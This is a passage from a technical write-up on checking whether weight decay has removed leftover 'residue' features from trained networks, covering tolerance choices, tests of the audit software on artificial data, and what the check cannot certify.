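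The tolerance needs to suit the measure. Residue that only weight decay is shrinking never levels off on a logarithmic axis, so it is more useful to find when the residue becomes too small to matter for the outputs. One can test this by deleting the residue and measuring the loss again.

Truong also tested the audit software on nine kinds of artificial data, including runs that ended too early, runs whose rank rose again, and heavy noise. The tests exposed an error in one version, which reported a definite ordering even though the correlation behind it was undefined. Anyone who automates the check could test their code the same way, using a few artificial curves whose correct verdict is known.

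### What the check cannot certify

A stable floor doesn't prove that a network has finished changing, as shown by the late changes in some of the networks studied by Truong and by Prakash and Martin. Doubling the length of a run makes it less likely that a later change will be missed, but no finite run can rule one out.

The check also applies only to the feature and layer that the experimenter chose. Residue may remain elsewhere, and the chosen layer may not matter much. In one of Sivasankar's earlier modular addition runs, deleting the layer in which synchronisation was measured reduced accuracy by only 11.9 percentage points, while deleting any other component reduced it by at least 88.

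A falling curve does not show what caused the fall, since gradient noise or the optimiser could produce a similar curve. Attributing the fall to weight decay would require an intervention on the joint plateau, such as Lin and Wang's brief changes to the weight decay.

Finally, the procedure depends on knowing what a clean feature looks like. For a task without a known solution, general measures such as effective rank or compressed size can still show that the network is changing, but not whether it is losing residue or something it needs.
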